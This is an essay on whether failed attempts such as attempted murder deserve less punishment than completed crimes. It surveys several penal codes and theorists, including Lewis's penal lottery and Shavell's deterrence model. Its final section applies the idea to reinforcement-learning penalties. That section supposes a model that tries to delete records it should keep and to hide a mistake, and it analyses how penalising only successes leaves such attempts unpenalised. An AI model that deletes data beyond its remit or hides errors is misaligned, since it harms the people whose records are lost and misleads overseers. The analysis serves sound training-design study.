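In Germany, section 23 of the Criminal Code allows but does not require courts to punish an attempt more leniently than the completed crime. If a court mitigates a life sentence, section 49 replaces it with a term of at least three years, and the general maximum for a fixed term is 15 years. Judges consider how close the attempt came to succeeding, how dangerous it was and how much determination the offender showed. An offender whose shot misses the victim's head by an inch may therefore receive less leniency than one whose shot goes wide.

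France sets the same maximum sentence for Pat and Jill. Article 121-4 of the Penal Code treats a person who attempts a serious crime as a perpetrator of that crime, and the maximum for premeditated murder is life imprisonment. But the judges and jurors may impose a much shorter sentence in either case, though generally not less than two years' imprisonment.

Italian courts must reduce the penalty for an attempt. Under Article 56 of the Penal Code, an attempt at a crime punishable by life imprisonment carries at least 12 years instead of life. For other crimes, the ordinary sentence is reduced by between one third and two thirds. An unpremeditated killing with no aggravating features normally carries 21 to 24 years, so an attempt carries 7 to 16 years.

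The table gives the resulting sentences for a planned killing with a gun. Planning alone does not make a killing murder under German law, so the German figures assume a further feature that does, such as treachery or a base motive.

| Code or guideline | Jill kills her victim | Pat misses | Treatment of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code (1962) | Life, or death where available | Ordinarily up to 10 years | One grade lower for the gravest felonies |
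| US federal law | Life or death | About 11 to 14 years recommended, 20 at most | Separate guideline for attempted murder |
| England and Wales | Mandatory life, with a minimum term usually starting at 30 years | 20 to 30 years recommended, life possible | Life is the maximum but is not mandatory |
| Germany | Life | 3 to 15 years if the court mitigates, otherwise life | Optional reduction |
| France | Up to life | Up to life | Same maximum |
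| Italy | Life | 12 to 24 years | Compulsory reduction |

These figures are not directly comparable across countries. In England, Jill must serve her whole minimum term before anyone can consider releasing her, while Pat would normally spend the last part of a fixed sentence outside prison under supervision. The gap between 30 years and 25 therefore understates the difference in the time they would spend in prison.

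### Equal maximums and equal sentences

Christopher (2004), in *Does Attempted Murder Deserve Greater Punishment than Murder?*, writes that almost every jurisdiction in the world punishes successful attempts more severely than failed ones. He relies on general remarks by Feinberg and the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and George Fletcher, not on a survey of codes. If the claim refers to maximum penalties, it is too broad, because France sets the same maximum for failed and successful attempts. It may still be true of the sentences courts impose, since judges can punish failed attempts less severely under the same maximum.

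In England, an attempt can receive a lower sentence than the completed offence even when both carry the same maximum. There is no separate sentencing guideline for attempting to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. Judges usually start with the guideline for the completed offence and then make an allowance for the attempt, according to Crimeline's case summary *Michael Morris Wood* (2019). The appeal judges in Wood's case thought the original sentence gave too little weight to the fact that his victim had escaped such an injury.

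Courts need not reduce the sentence for an attempt as a separate step, however. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Paul Hope* (2025), a man who had repeatedly strangled his mother complained that the trial judge had not reduced his sentence for an attempt. The appeal judges agreed that courts should generally do so, but dismissed his appeal. The trial judge had already put the case in a lower category of harm because the attack had not caused the gravest injuries, and a second reduction would have counted the same fact twice.

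The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission also doubts that attempts and completed crimes receive equal sentences in American states that set the same maximum for both. Its evidence is an observation in a British textbook by Glanville Williams, which two later authors repeated. The observation supports the Commission's doubt but does not measure the difference in sentences.

### Voluntary abandonment

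Suppose Pat follows her victim and aims a gun at him, intending to kill him, then changes her mind and goes home. She may already have committed attempted murder, because aiming the gun was a substantial step towards killing him. The Model Penal Code still gives her a defence if she abandoned the effort, or prevented the crime, in circumstances showing "a complete and voluntary renunciation" of her criminal purpose. She cannot use this defence if she stopped because she noticed a police car or something else that made the killing harder or her arrest more likely. She also cannot use it if she was only postponing the killing until a better time or had chosen another victim.

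French law also spares people who voluntarily abandon a crime, because its definition of an attempt requires that something independent of the offender's will interrupted the crime or made it fail. Under section 24 of the German code, a person who voluntarily gives up the crime is not punished for the attempt, and under Italian law she is liable only for any other offence she has already committed. American states are divided on whether abandonment is a defence, and the Congressional Research Service reports that federal courts reject it once a defendant has gone beyond preparation. English law does not recognise the defence, although a change of heart can reduce the sentence.

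A subjectivist can accept this defence without giving weight to outcome luck. The victim survives because Pat decided not to shoot, and we learn something about her from that decision that we would not learn if the victim had survived by sidestepping. The decision also gives a court worried about future danger some reason to think she is less of a threat.

If police arrest Pat while she is taking aim, she loses the chance to use this defence. A shorter sentence accounts for the possibility that she would have used it. That possibility is small for someone who was about to take the final step, and the federal guidelines give such a person no reduction.

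The legal theorist Andrew Ashworth proposes punishing attempts as severely as successful crimes only when the attempt is complete, as Bittner explains in *Punishment for Criminal Attempts* (2008). Police could still arrest a would-be shooter before she fires, but she would not automatically receive a murderer's sentence. Bittner objects that the line between complete and incomplete attempts is clear for shooters but much less clear for crimes such as burglary and sexual assault.

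It is also unclear whether a person can abandon an attempt after taking the last planned step. Christopher describes an American case, *State v. Smith*, in which a man stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, wept, and drove him to hospital. The uncle survived. The court rejected the defence because Smith had already done substantial harm and his attempt was complete. Christopher compares him with an imaginary second attacker who walks away, intending his uncle to die, and argues that Smith is clearly less blameworthy. That seems right, but the difference lies in what each man did after the stabbing, so it does not show that the victim's survival makes the stabbing itself less wrong.

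Under German law, Smith would probably not be liable for attempted murder, because he voluntarily prevented the death, but he would still be guilty of wounding his uncle. Under Italian law, he would still be liable for the attempt, but his sentence would be reduced by a third to a half.

If Pat shoots and misses, believes she can fire again, and freely decides not to, German courts generally allow her to rely on section 24. If she knows the gun is empty, she has nothing left to give up, and she remains guilty of attempted murder. Her punishment can therefore depend on whether she had a second bullet, even if she would have decided not to fire again either way.

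## The dispute over two shooters, one of whom misses

If a bird flew into the path of Pat's bullet and her case were otherwise the same as Jill's, most of the codes described above would still require or allow a shorter sentence for Pat. Moore calls the opposing opinion, that the two deserve equal punishment, "the standard educated view", and Christopher thinks perhaps a majority of criminal-law theorists hold it.

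Judges sometimes seem uneasy about the reduction even as they make it. Duff quotes a judge sentencing a man who had thrown corrosive fluid at a girl but failed to burn her. The judge told him that the failure did not "redound to your credit", but substantially reduced his sentence because of it.

### The argument for equal punishment

*The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (Kadish 1994) and *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* (Feinberg) both defend the subjectivist position, and their reasoning combines into one argument.

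1. Offenders who are equally blameworthy should receive equal punishment, unless unequal punishment would help to prevent crime.
2. How blameworthy an offender is depends on what she chose to do, including her intentions, beliefs and motives.
3. Pat and Jill made the same choice with the same intentions, beliefs and motives.
4. Only the bird distinguishes their cases, and Pat neither sent it nor knew it was coming.
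5. So Pat and Jill are equally blameworthy.
6. Punishing Pat less would not help to prevent crime.
7. So Pat and Jill should receive equal punishment.

Kadish compares the usual rule of punishing failed attempts less than completed crimes with a law that halves the punishment for any crime committed on the night of a half-moon. He also describes a man who stabbed his son and received two years in prison for what Kadish treats as attempted murder. The man was on parole when his son died in hospital, and the prosecutor charged him with murder. He had done nothing since the stabbing to account for the heavier charge.

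Objectivists mostly reject step 2. Feinberg defends the step by listing what courts and ordinary people already consider when they assess blame, such as cruelty, greed, provocation, duress, mental illness and whether the offender planned the crime. He finds it implausible that, after weighing all of this, we should change the verdict because of an event that doesn't reflect the offender's character.

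If Nagel is right that luck also affects people's characters and opportunities, step 2 may seem to exclude too little. Kadish replies that a person who has the bad luck to be tempted still chooses to give in, whereas the bird arrives after Pat has chosen. This is the narrower claim about control that the regress argument did not refute, and Kadish supports it by appealing to a settled moral understanding that people deserve blame for their choices. An objectivist could answer that it is just as settled that killers deserve more blame than people who miss.

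Step 6 is partly a question of fact. Kadish argues that Pat is as dangerous as Jill, so a court that wants to reform Pat or keep her away from other people has no reason to release her sooner. He also finds exceptions to the Model Penal Code drafters' argument that a heavy penalty for failing adds little deterrence. A successful bribe usually leaves nobody with a reason to complain, so someone considering one may worry more about the penalty for a failed attempt, such as an offer to an undercover officer.

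Christopher adapts an opposing argument from Jeremy Bentham for punishing attempted murder less than murder. If both carried the same penalty, Pat would have nothing further to lose by firing again. Kadish doubts that shorter sentences persuade many people to stop before they finish a crime, but a lighter penalty might still influence someone who can see that she has missed. Bentham's argument may therefore justify some reduction. However, it doesn't settle what Pat deserves for the shot she has already fired, because it concerns only what she might do next.

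### Disagreements among subjectivists

Subjectivists agree about Pat and the bird, but they disagree about which other failures the argument covers. Ashworth (1988) argues in *Criminal Attempts and the Role of Resulting Harm Under the Code* that an offender who fails through misjudgment is no less culpable than one who fails through chance, so Pat would be just as culpable if she had missed because she aimed badly. Kadish similarly thinks Professor Moriarty deserves full punishment for shooting at a shadow he mistakes for Sherlock Holmes. But Kadish allows that a court might treat someone differently if any sane person could see that the plan was hopeless, as when a thief tries to open a safe with incantations.

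Equal punishment is harder to justify for incomplete attempts, because Pat might have stopped if the police had not arrested her first. Kadish answers that the law already requires her to have taken substantial steps towards the crime. He adds that if we owe her the freedom to make a final choice, we should not punish her at all, since imprisoning her for two years disregards that freedom as much as imprisoning her for four. That doesn't seem to follow, because doubt about whether she would have fired could reduce her blame without removing it. Ashworth's proposal avoids this problem by limiting equal punishment to complete attempts.

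The argument also extends to people who take risks without intending harm. Kadish's example is Malone, who killed his friend by firing at him in a game of Russian roulette and was convicted of second-degree murder. If the chamber had been empty, Malone might not have been guilty of any crime under traditional law, and his act would be only a minor offence under modern laws against endangering others. Kadish thinks he would have been just as culpable and dangerous. The deterrence argument is also stronger here than in Pat's case, because a reckless person doesn't expect to cause harm and so has little reason to fear a penalty that depends on it.

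Not all subjectivists rely on the control principle. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend a criminal code that would define every offence as attempting or risking harm. According to Lamond's *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, they argue that nobody has established that outcomes matter, and that a law that refers to outcomes faces insoluble problems about causation. Objections to the control principle, such as Moore's about the killer who fires at point-blank range, therefore do not affect their position. Simester does not rely on the principle either. He thinks an offender's blame depends on how badly she responded to the reasons against her act, and that this is fixed when she acts.

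The practical proposals vary too. Feinberg would remove the victim's death from the definition of murder and create a single crime called "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior". It would cover killings, attempted killings and unreasonable risks to life, even risks the offender did not notice. Courts would still distinguish deliberate acts from careless ones. Feinberg leaves open how severe the penalties should be. Simester would keep murder and attempted murder as separate convictions but give them equal sentences, other things being equal.

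Kadish criticizes the present law but is cautious about reforming it. He believes that most people feel strongly that results matter, and he worries that a law that openly defied this feeling could damage related moral beliefs. Feinberg considers this position consistent. He argues that a belief's popularity can be a good reason to leave a law alone without being evidence that the belief is true. Feinberg directs this argument against George Fletcher, who defends the usual rule by appealing to ordinary people's moral sense and admits that he cannot fully explain why harm matters.

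### Moore on wrongdoing and guilt

Moore agrees that Pat and Jill made equally culpable choices. But he thinks the blame a person deserves overall also depends on the wrong she did, and killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill. Tiffany's formula has a similar structure, with wrongness and responsibility as separate factors. So the dispute is over why the wrong should count in addition to the choice.

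In *Wrongdoing by Results*, Gardner (2012) describes Moore's favourite argument as an appeal to guilt. People feel guiltier when they cause a harm than when they only try to cause it or unreasonably risk it. Moore infers that they feel guiltier because they are more blameworthy. Wolf would say that the extra feeling is agent-regret, which Williams attributed to his lorry driver. Moore answers that people are not especially likely to confuse guilt with agent-regret, and Gardner agrees with him.

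Gardner also thinks results matter morally but finds the argument circular. To infer Jill's actual guilt from her feeling, Moore has to assume that the feeling is appropriate. It is appropriate only if causing a death makes her more blameworthy, which is what Moore set out to show. Gardner compares the feeling to the unease that a man with a prejudiced upbringing might have when he sees two men embrace. The man may feel uneasy even though he knows they are doing nothing wrong, so his unease is not evidence of wrongdoing.

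Moore can point out that emotions sometimes respond to real moral features of a situation, but he would still need a reason to think that this one does. Katz (2000), in *Why the Successful Assassin Is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, reports Moore's own warning that most people know the law punishes attempts less, and that this knowledge may influence their judgments about particular cases. It could also influence their feelings of guilt.

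Fletcher makes the stronger claim that guilt and remorse are appropriate only when someone has done harm, and that a would-be killer who misses should feel shame instead. Feinberg disputes this with the example of a modern Othello who shoots at Desdemona in a jealous rage and narrowly misses. A few hours later, he might beg her forgiveness and demand to be punished. It would be odd to tell him he had nothing to feel guilty about. Feinberg explains that guilt can be a response to having disobeyed a moral authority one accepts, whether or not anyone suffered.

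Othello's case refutes Fletcher's claim but not Moore's, because Othello might have felt even guiltier if he had killed Desdemona. Feinberg explains remorse differently, as an intense wish that an event had never happened. Othello would have much more to wish away if Desdemona were dead, so his greater remorse would be understandable even if he were no more to blame.

Gardner prefers a different argument for the importance of results. He argues that if we have no moral reason to avoid killing people, we have no moral reason to avoid trying to kill them either. We could then assess neither Pat's attempt nor Jill's success. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks results have no moral importance at all, but Simester can accept it. He agrees that killing is a worse wrong than attempting to kill, and denies only that the killer deserves more blame.

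### Duff on what a court tells the offender

Duff bases his defence of lighter sentences for attempts on a theory of punishment as communication, which Kadish summarises. In this theory, a court punishes an offender partly to make her understand what she did and repent of it. By giving Pat a lighter sentence than Jill, the court tells Pat that she is as culpable as a murderer but that everyone, including her, should be grateful that her victim is alive.

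Kadish doubts that anyone needs a shorter sentence to understand this. We already know that it would have been worse if an attempted rapist had succeeded. A judge can say so in court and still impose the full sentence, and an offender who is capable of repenting would presumably understand. Duff could reply that words alone only weakly express how much someone's survival matters, but this seems a better reason for some public acknowledgement than for releasing Pat several years before Jill.

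The victims' point of view gives Duff's position some support, since Jill killed someone and his family have a grievance against her that the family of Pat's intended victim do not have against Pat. Zipursky (2008) develops this idea in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*. He thinks that whether we may legitimately respond to someone in a particular way depends both on how much fault her conduct expresses and on whether a harmful event counts as something she did. Pat and Jill are equally at fault, but only Jill killed someone. Zipursky concludes that Jill is more blameworthy and that the law may punish her more severely, though he adds that this does not settle whether a court should do so.

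Zipursky begins with tort law, which governs claims for compensation, and there the injury clearly matters. Feinberg argues that many people wrongly apply this model to criminal law, concluding that Jill deserves more punishment because she owes more compensation. Zipursky avoids this mistake by arguing separately that moral blame has the same structure. But Zimmerman could accept that only Jill killed someone and still deny that the killing increases the degree of her blame.

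Kadish also answers a less common defence of the usual rule. The philosopher Peter Winch held that a person becomes something evil by doing something evil, so Jill has become a murderer and Pat has not. Kadish thinks Pat would be deceiving herself if she felt she was a better person because of the bird, and that punishment should in any case depend on what people do.

Michael Davis imagines an auction of licences to break the law. Bidders would pay less for a licence to try and fail than for a licence to succeed, so he argues that an offender who fails has taken a smaller unfair advantage over law-abiding people. Kadish finds this plausible for tax evasion. But when people read about a murder, he says, they are angry about what the killer did to the victim, not about an advantage he gained over them. Davis's argument also seems to require that a licence to murder could be priced, and that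 law-abiding people would want to buy one.

### Whether success earns more praise

If outcomes can increase praise, it seems arbitrary to deny that they can increase blame. Duff presents the subjectivist view that someone who does all he can to save a life deserves as much credit if he fails through no fault of his own as if he succeeds. In Simester's example, Jane sends Keith roses to cheer him up, but the florist delivers them to the wrong address. Simester thinks she deserves as much praise as if she had succeeded.

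Lamond sees an ambiguity in this. Jane certainly deserves as much praise for sending the flowers as if they had arrived, because she made the same attempt. It is less clear that she deserves as much as she would for actually cheering Keith up. A subjectivist can answer that Keith would then have more reason to be happy but no more reason to admire her.

Katz supports his view with the example of scientific prizes. Frederick Banting received the Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin, although one critic described the experiments that led to it as wrongly conceived, conducted and interpreted. Most people do not think a more careful researcher who missed the discovery deserved the prize instead. Katz admits that this may show only that praise works differently from blame. Scientists receive credit even for consequences of their discoveries that they never foresaw, but few people would punish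 a killer for further deaths the killer did not foresee. Prizes can also serve purposes other than assessing character, such as encouraging useful research.

### Katz's three poisoners

Katz thinks appeals to luck are unlikely to persuade anyone who distrusts luck, so he offers an argument that doesn't rely on luck. He compares three men who each poison five people, intending to kill them.

- **Michael** lets his victims die. He could save them only by killing a bystander and giving them the bystander's organs, and he rightly refuses to do this.
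- **Larry** changes his mind after giving the poison. He kills a bystander and uses the organs to save all five victims.
- **Stephen** gives a dose that is too weak, and his victims survive.

Stephen seems less wicked than Larry, because both tried and failed to kill five people, but Larry also murdered a bystander. Katz argues that Larry is less wicked than Michael, because Larry killed one person and Michael killed five. If both comparisons are right, Stephen is less wicked than Michael. Michael and Stephen differ in the same way as Jill and Pat, so Katz concludes that a successful killer is worse than one who fails.

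A subjectivist will reject the comparison between Larry and Michael, because if an attempted murder is as bad as a murder, Larry has the equivalent of six murders on his record and Michael has five. Katz answers by introducing Larry Jr., who plans from the start to poison five people and save them by killing a sixth. Larry Jr. intends only one death, so even a subjectivist can agree that he is less wicked than Michael. Katz then supposes that both Larry Jr. and Larry waver over whether to save their victims. Larry Jr. decides to save them seconds before he gives the poison, and Larry decides seconds afterwards. Katz argues that a few seconds make little difference, so Larry must also be less wicked than Michael.

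The argument seems to fail here because the two Larrys are not equally culpable. The undecided Larry has not settled on killing anyone when he gives the poison, whereas the Larry whom Katz compares with Stephen wants all five victims to die. For a subjectivist, the intention with which someone gives poison is one of the most important facts about what he has done, and it can change in seconds. Katz replies that giving the poison is only one step in a long process that includes planning the crime and buying the ingredients, and that blame increases gradually throughout. But the poisoner can pour the poison away without harming anyone until he gives it, after which five people will die unless someone saves them.

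Katz considers four other objections.

| Objection | Katz's reply |
|---|---|
| Adding up a person's wrongs treats morality as a matter of totals, which people who believe in absolute prohibitions should reject. | We can say that five past murders are worse than one without saying that anyone may commit one to prevent five. |
| Larry improves his record by doing something wrong, which is absurd. | This can happen whenever morality forbids a useful act. Torturing a child to save ten people is wrong, even if the rescue would leave the torturer with a better record than someone who did neither. |
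| Stephen may be better than Larry, and Larry better than Michael, without Stephen being better than Michael. | If comparisons of blame did not carry over in this way, proportionate punishment would make no sense. Accepting outcome luck is a smaller price. |
| If Larry fails to kill the bystander, his five victims die and his record is worse than if he had succeeded. | This is true, so an attempt is usually but not always less wicked than the completed crime. |

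Katz also appeals to Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which can make a person feel that she is living any life she likes. Most people would rather achieve something than merely have the experience of achieving it. Katz infers that a person should feel guiltier about a real murder than about one in the machine. But a user who knows her victim is imaginary has not tried to kill anybody. The example is relevant to Pat only if the user believes the murder is real, and then it is much less obvious that she should feel less guilty than a murderer.

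### Christopher on attempts that deserve more punishment

Christopher tries to defend unequal punishment without relying on luck or on unusual hypothetical cases. He returns to Smith, who stabbed his uncle and then drove him to hospital, and the imaginary attacker who stabs his uncle and walks away. He argues that anyone who endangers another person has a duty to help them, which many American states enforce through the criminal law. The attacker who walks away commits a further wrong by breaking this duty. Smith fulfils it by making a genuine effort to save his uncle, whether or not his uncle survives.

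A subjectivist can accept all of this, because deciding whether to help is a choice. Christopher thinks this leads to an awkward result when the outcomes are reversed.

| | The attacker tries to save the victim | The attacker walks away |
|---|---|---|
| **The victim survives** | Attempted murder | Attempted murder and a failure to help |
| **The victim dies** | Murder, despite an effort to help | Murder and a failure to help |

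If results do not matter, an attacker who walks away from a victim who happens to survive is worse than one who tries everything he can to save a victim who dies. Subjectivists must therefore accept punishing some attempted murders more severely than some murders. Christopher suggests that this is even harder to accept than punishing attempted murder and murder equally, and that it may persuade less committed subjectivists to give up their view.

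Suppose one attacker stabs a man and leaves him to die, but a passing stranger saves the victim. Another stabs a man, regrets it and tries desperately to save him, but the victim dies. It is reasonable to blame the first attacker more, although he committed attempted murder and the second committed murder. This sounds less strange when we describe what the attackers did than when we only name their crimes. Katz, who defends outcome luck, also accepts that an attempt can sometimes be worse than a completed crime, so one need not be a subjectivist to accept this.

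Christopher is right that a simple rule of equal sentences would punish Smith as severely as the man who walked away, if the court ignored what the attackers did after the stabbing. But the usual rule distinguishes them only because one uncle lived and the other died, so it would have treated Smith as a murderer if the hospital had failed to save his uncle. A court could avoid both problems by directly considering whether each attacker tried to help.

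### How far each argument reaches

Few of these arguments apply to every failed wrong. Some require the offender to have finished acting, and others require a victim or an offender with certain feelings.

| Argument | Attempts it covers | Does it cover recklessness? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadish and Feinberg on equal blame | Complete attempts most clearly | Yes | An offender who makes choices |
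| Moore on guilt | Mainly complete attempts | Yes | People whose feelings of guilt are reliable |
| Duff on communication | Complete attempts most clearly | It could | An offender who can understand and repent |
| Zipursky on responses to harm | Any attempt, compared with the completed crime | Yes, and negligence too | An injury that counts as the offender's act |
| Katz on the three poisoners | Complete attempts | Not as he presents it | A poisoner who changes his mind |
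| Christopher on the duty to help | Complete attempts that leave time to help | It could | A victim whom the offender has put in danger |

Christopher's argument does not distinguish Pat from Jill if Jill's victim dies instantly. Pat's target needs no help because the bird deflected the bullet, and Jill has no chance to help a victim who is already dead. Katz's argument applies to them only if his comparison between Larry and Michael is sound.

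Moore treats feelings of guilt as evidence about how wrong an act is, so a killer who feels none could still deserve more blame than a shooter who misses. Duff's argument depends more directly on whether the offender can repent, because leading her to do so is part of the court's purpose. If Pat were incapable of repentance, Duff would need another reason to give her a shorter sentence, such as what the court would communicate to her intended victim or the public.

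## David Lewis's penal lottery and penalties in AI training

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis suggested a defence of lighter sentences for failed attempts that does not depend on anyone's feelings of guilt or capacity to repent. Lewis calls his shooters Dee and Dum, but the argument applies equally to Jill and Pat. He agrees with the subjectivists that the two are equally guilty. He suggests that the law may treat them equally even though their sentences differ, because it exposes both to a risk of the heavier penalty, which only Jill is unlucky enough to receive.

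Lewis first rejects several older defences. One is Bentham's worry that Pat might as well fire again. Lewis answers that a court could punish two attempts more severely than one, whether or not either succeeded.

Another defence treats success as a sign of determination. Lewis accepts that a carefully planned attempt deserves more punishment than a halfhearted one, partly because it puts the victim at greater risk. But success is an unreliable sign of determination, since careful plans often fail and careless ones sometimes work. He imagines discovering that older offenders tend to be more determined, and that age is a better guide to determination than success is. It would still be unjust to lengthen a sentence because of the offender's age. A court that cares about determination should consider all the evidence of it.

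### From drawing straws to the present law

A penal lottery is a punishment that exposes a convicted person to a risk of harm. Lewis's historical example is decimation, in which each soldier in a mutinous regiment faced a one-in-ten chance of execution. He thinks a sentence in a violent prison is partly a lottery too, although judges don't describe it as one.

Lewis imagines a law under which everyone convicted of trying to kill must draw a straw, and those who draw a short one are executed. (Readers who oppose the death penalty can substitute another maximum penalty.) The offender's risk of death equals the risk she imposed on her victim. If her victim had an 80% chance of dying, eight of the ten straws are short. If the chance was 40%, four are short. Lewis then changes the procedure one step at a time.

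1. The offender draws her straw on the steps of the gallows.
2. An official draws for her in secret before the trial, once for each level of risk the court might find, and reveals the result only if she is convicted.
3. The official announces the results at once, so everyone may know during the trial that she will escape death whatever the verdict.
4. Winners serve a short prison sentence instead of going free, so that people still take the trial seriously.
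5. A re-enactment of the crime with a volunteer victim replaces the straws. If the volunteer dies, the offender loses.
6. The original crime replaces the re-enactment. If the real victim died, the offender dies, and if he lived, she serves the short sentence.

Lewis claims that no step makes the procedure less just, and that the last version is what courts already do. The last version is also more practical, because nobody has to volunteer as a victim and the court does not have to work out whether the risk was 80% or 40%. The court also doesn't have to decide whether "risk" means the objective chance of death or the chance as the offender saw it, because the crime itself matches both.

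On this account, Jill's heavier sentence no more shows that she is guiltier than drawing a short straw would. Lewis thinks we are easily confused because the death is both the harm she did and the way she lost her lottery. He adds in a footnote that if the risk was exactly even, a court could reverse the rule, so that the offender loses if her victim lives. Pat would then be put to death and Jill would serve the short sentence. Hardly anyone who supports the present law would accept this, which suggests that most of its supporters don't think of it as a lottery. That doesn't refute Lewis, because he is asking whether the practice could be just, not why people support it.

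### Whether equal chances are equal treatment

Lewis presents the question of whether the lottery is fair as a dialogue between two speakers, Yes and No. Yes argues that offenders who face the same lottery with the same odds receive equal treatment, and that Fortune, not the state, is responsible for their different fates. No replies that the state handed them over to Fortune. Yes points out that we also expose astronauts and soldiers to unusual risks. When No objects that astronauts volunteer, Yes answers that some soldiers do not, and that criminals do if they know the penalty.

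No then argues that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally. Yes replies that courts do not give a cheerful prisoner extra years to make him as miserable as a gloomy one, so they equalise only their own contribution to each person's expected suffering. Yes adds that we already accept lotteries as a fair way to allocate burdens that are impossible or costly to divide. Lewis thinks Yes is winning the argument but suspects that No is right. He concludes that the present practice is just if and only if an open penal lottery would be. On whether it is just, he writes, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

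The appeal to indivisible burdens seems to be the weakest part of Yes's case. If an army needs one more soldier and two men are eligible, it has to conscript one or the other, so it may be fair to draw lots. But prison time is easy to divide. A court could give Pat and Jill the same number of years, so it needs a reason to decide their sentences by lot instead.

Kadish objects that any lottery separates punishment from desert. If judges let each offender throw dice and halved the sentence for a low score, two equally guilty people would serve different terms for no good reason. He compares the loser to a child who is spanked twice while his sister is spanked once for the same offence. Telling the boy that his parents had left it to chance would not help. Michael Davis replies that an undeserved reduction for one offender does no injustice to the other, who merely feels envy. Kadish thinks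 envy does not explain the loser's complaint when the state itself runs the lottery.

Yes's attempt to blame Fortune also depends on a distinction between what the state does and what it allows. Enoch, in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, denies that this distinction matters morally when the state is acting. If he is right, the state cannot excuse itself by saying that Fortune chose the loser. But No relies on the same distinction when he says that adding to Fortune's inequalities is worse than failing to correct them, so Enoch's claim weakens both speakers' arguments. Enoch's own case against luck in the law also assumes that there is no moral luck.

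In *Moral Luck and Liability Lotteries* (2010), Sela considers lotteries for compensation as well as punishment. He argues that they presuppose a political order, although a wrongdoer's liability does not seem to. He also argues that separating liability from the outcome removes the justification for that liability. This is most convincing for compensation, since a careless driver usually has to pay for a broken leg because he broke it. Sela's last objection is that luck affects more than what happens after a wrongdoer acts. A lottery might give two shooters equal odds once they have fired, but it would not correct for the luck that put only some people in a position to shoot.

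### When it pays to punish attempts

Economists usually ask instead how to prevent the most harm with the least punishment. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, assumes that a penalty deters an offender if its expected size exceeds the expected benefit of the crime. Punishing attempts as well as successes increases deterrence because it makes a penalty more likely.

Suppose a successful burglary is worth as much to a burglar as four years of freedom. He has a 50% chance of success, so his expected gain is two years. The police catch one burglar in five, whether or not the burglary succeeds. If courts punish only successful burglars, the sentence must exceed 20 years to deter him, because at 20 years his expected punishment (0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 years) only equals his expected gain. If they punish every attempt, anything over ten years is enough. A legislature that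 will not imprison burglars for more than 15 years can deter him only by punishing failed attempts too. This may take little extra police work, since the police will catch some failed burglars while looking for successful ones.

Shavell argues that a court with full information about an act can calculate the potential harm and impose the same penalty whether or not the harm occurred. If the court knows less, it needs evidence of how likely the attempt was to succeed, and the outcome can provide some. If a poisoner's victim survives, the dose may have been too small to kill. But if a bird deflects Pat's bullet, the court learns nothing about how well she aimed.

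Deterrence gives a better reason for leniency towards people who stop. Suppose burglary carries a ten-year sentence and a burglar has second thoughts after forcing a window. Going on is now worth only a year and a half of freedom to him, and the expected sentence is 0.2 × 10 = 2 years, so he would lose half a year on balance. His expected sentence if he stops depends on how the law treats unfinished attempts.

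| Sentence if he stops | Expected sentence if he stops | His better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | Go on |
| 5 years | 1 year | Go on |
| 2 years | 0.4 years | Stop |
| None | None | Stop |

Halving the sentence does not change his mind, which fits Kadish's doubt about shorter sentences. A complete defence for people who abandon a crime, like the one in the Model Penal Code, gives a much stronger incentive to stop. Courts can still impose the full penalty on a burglar whom the police interrupt, provided they can tell interruption from abandonment. But the defence also makes it less risky to begin a crime.

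### The same penalties in training

Developers face a similar choice when they train an AI model by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program scores each try, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A penalty is a deduction from the score. It can change the model's behaviour whether or not an AI can really be punished.

Suppose a model in training sometimes tries to delete records that it should keep, and each attempt has a 0.05 probability of success. The developer could deduct 20 points for each success, or 1 point for every attempt. The average deduction per attempt is the same, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. But a deduction for every attempt is always 1, while a deduction for success is usually 0 and occasionally 20. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from the average, is

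**20 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4**

The probability that 20 independent attempts all go unpenalised is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In more than a third of such series, the penalty would have done nothing during training to discourage the attempts.

The problem grows as success becomes rarer. If the probability of success is p, the developer must deduct 1/p points per success to keep the average deduction at 1, and the standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p).

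| Probability of success | Deduction per success | Standard deviation | Probability that 20 attempts go unpenalised | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.4 | 0.36 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.9 | 0.82 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.98 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.998 | 29,956 |

With enough attempts, the differences average out. The standard error of the average deduction falls to a tenth of a point after 1,900 attempts at a probability of 0.05, and after 99,900 attempts at a probability of 0.001.

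This matters more in training than in criminal law. The threat of prison can deter a burglar who has never been there, but a deduction affects the model only after the program has applied it. If the developer penalises only successes, the first penalty comes only after the first success, so the scheme is useless where a single success is unacceptable, however large the deduction. Training in a simulation avoids the damage, but the developer can then record failed attempts as well and has little reason to ignore them.

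Penalising only successes does keep one advantage of Lewis's lottery, which is that nobody has to estimate the risk. With a fixed deduction of 20 points for each success, a dangerous attempt automatically has a higher average penalty than a hopeless one. But this also lets bad habits persist in a model that fails because it lacks skill. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average penalty is only 0.02 points per attempt. If each attempt earns even 0.1 points in some other way, training will tend to encourage the habit, which could remain after the model becomes more skilled.

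Stopping early raises the same issue as it did for the burglar. Suppose the model loses 1 point as soon as it starts an attempt, and going on would gain it half a point by hiding a mistake. Going on then scores better than stopping. If stopping reduces the deduction to 0.2, going on gains half a point but loses an extra 0.8, so stopping scores better, though never starting still scores best.

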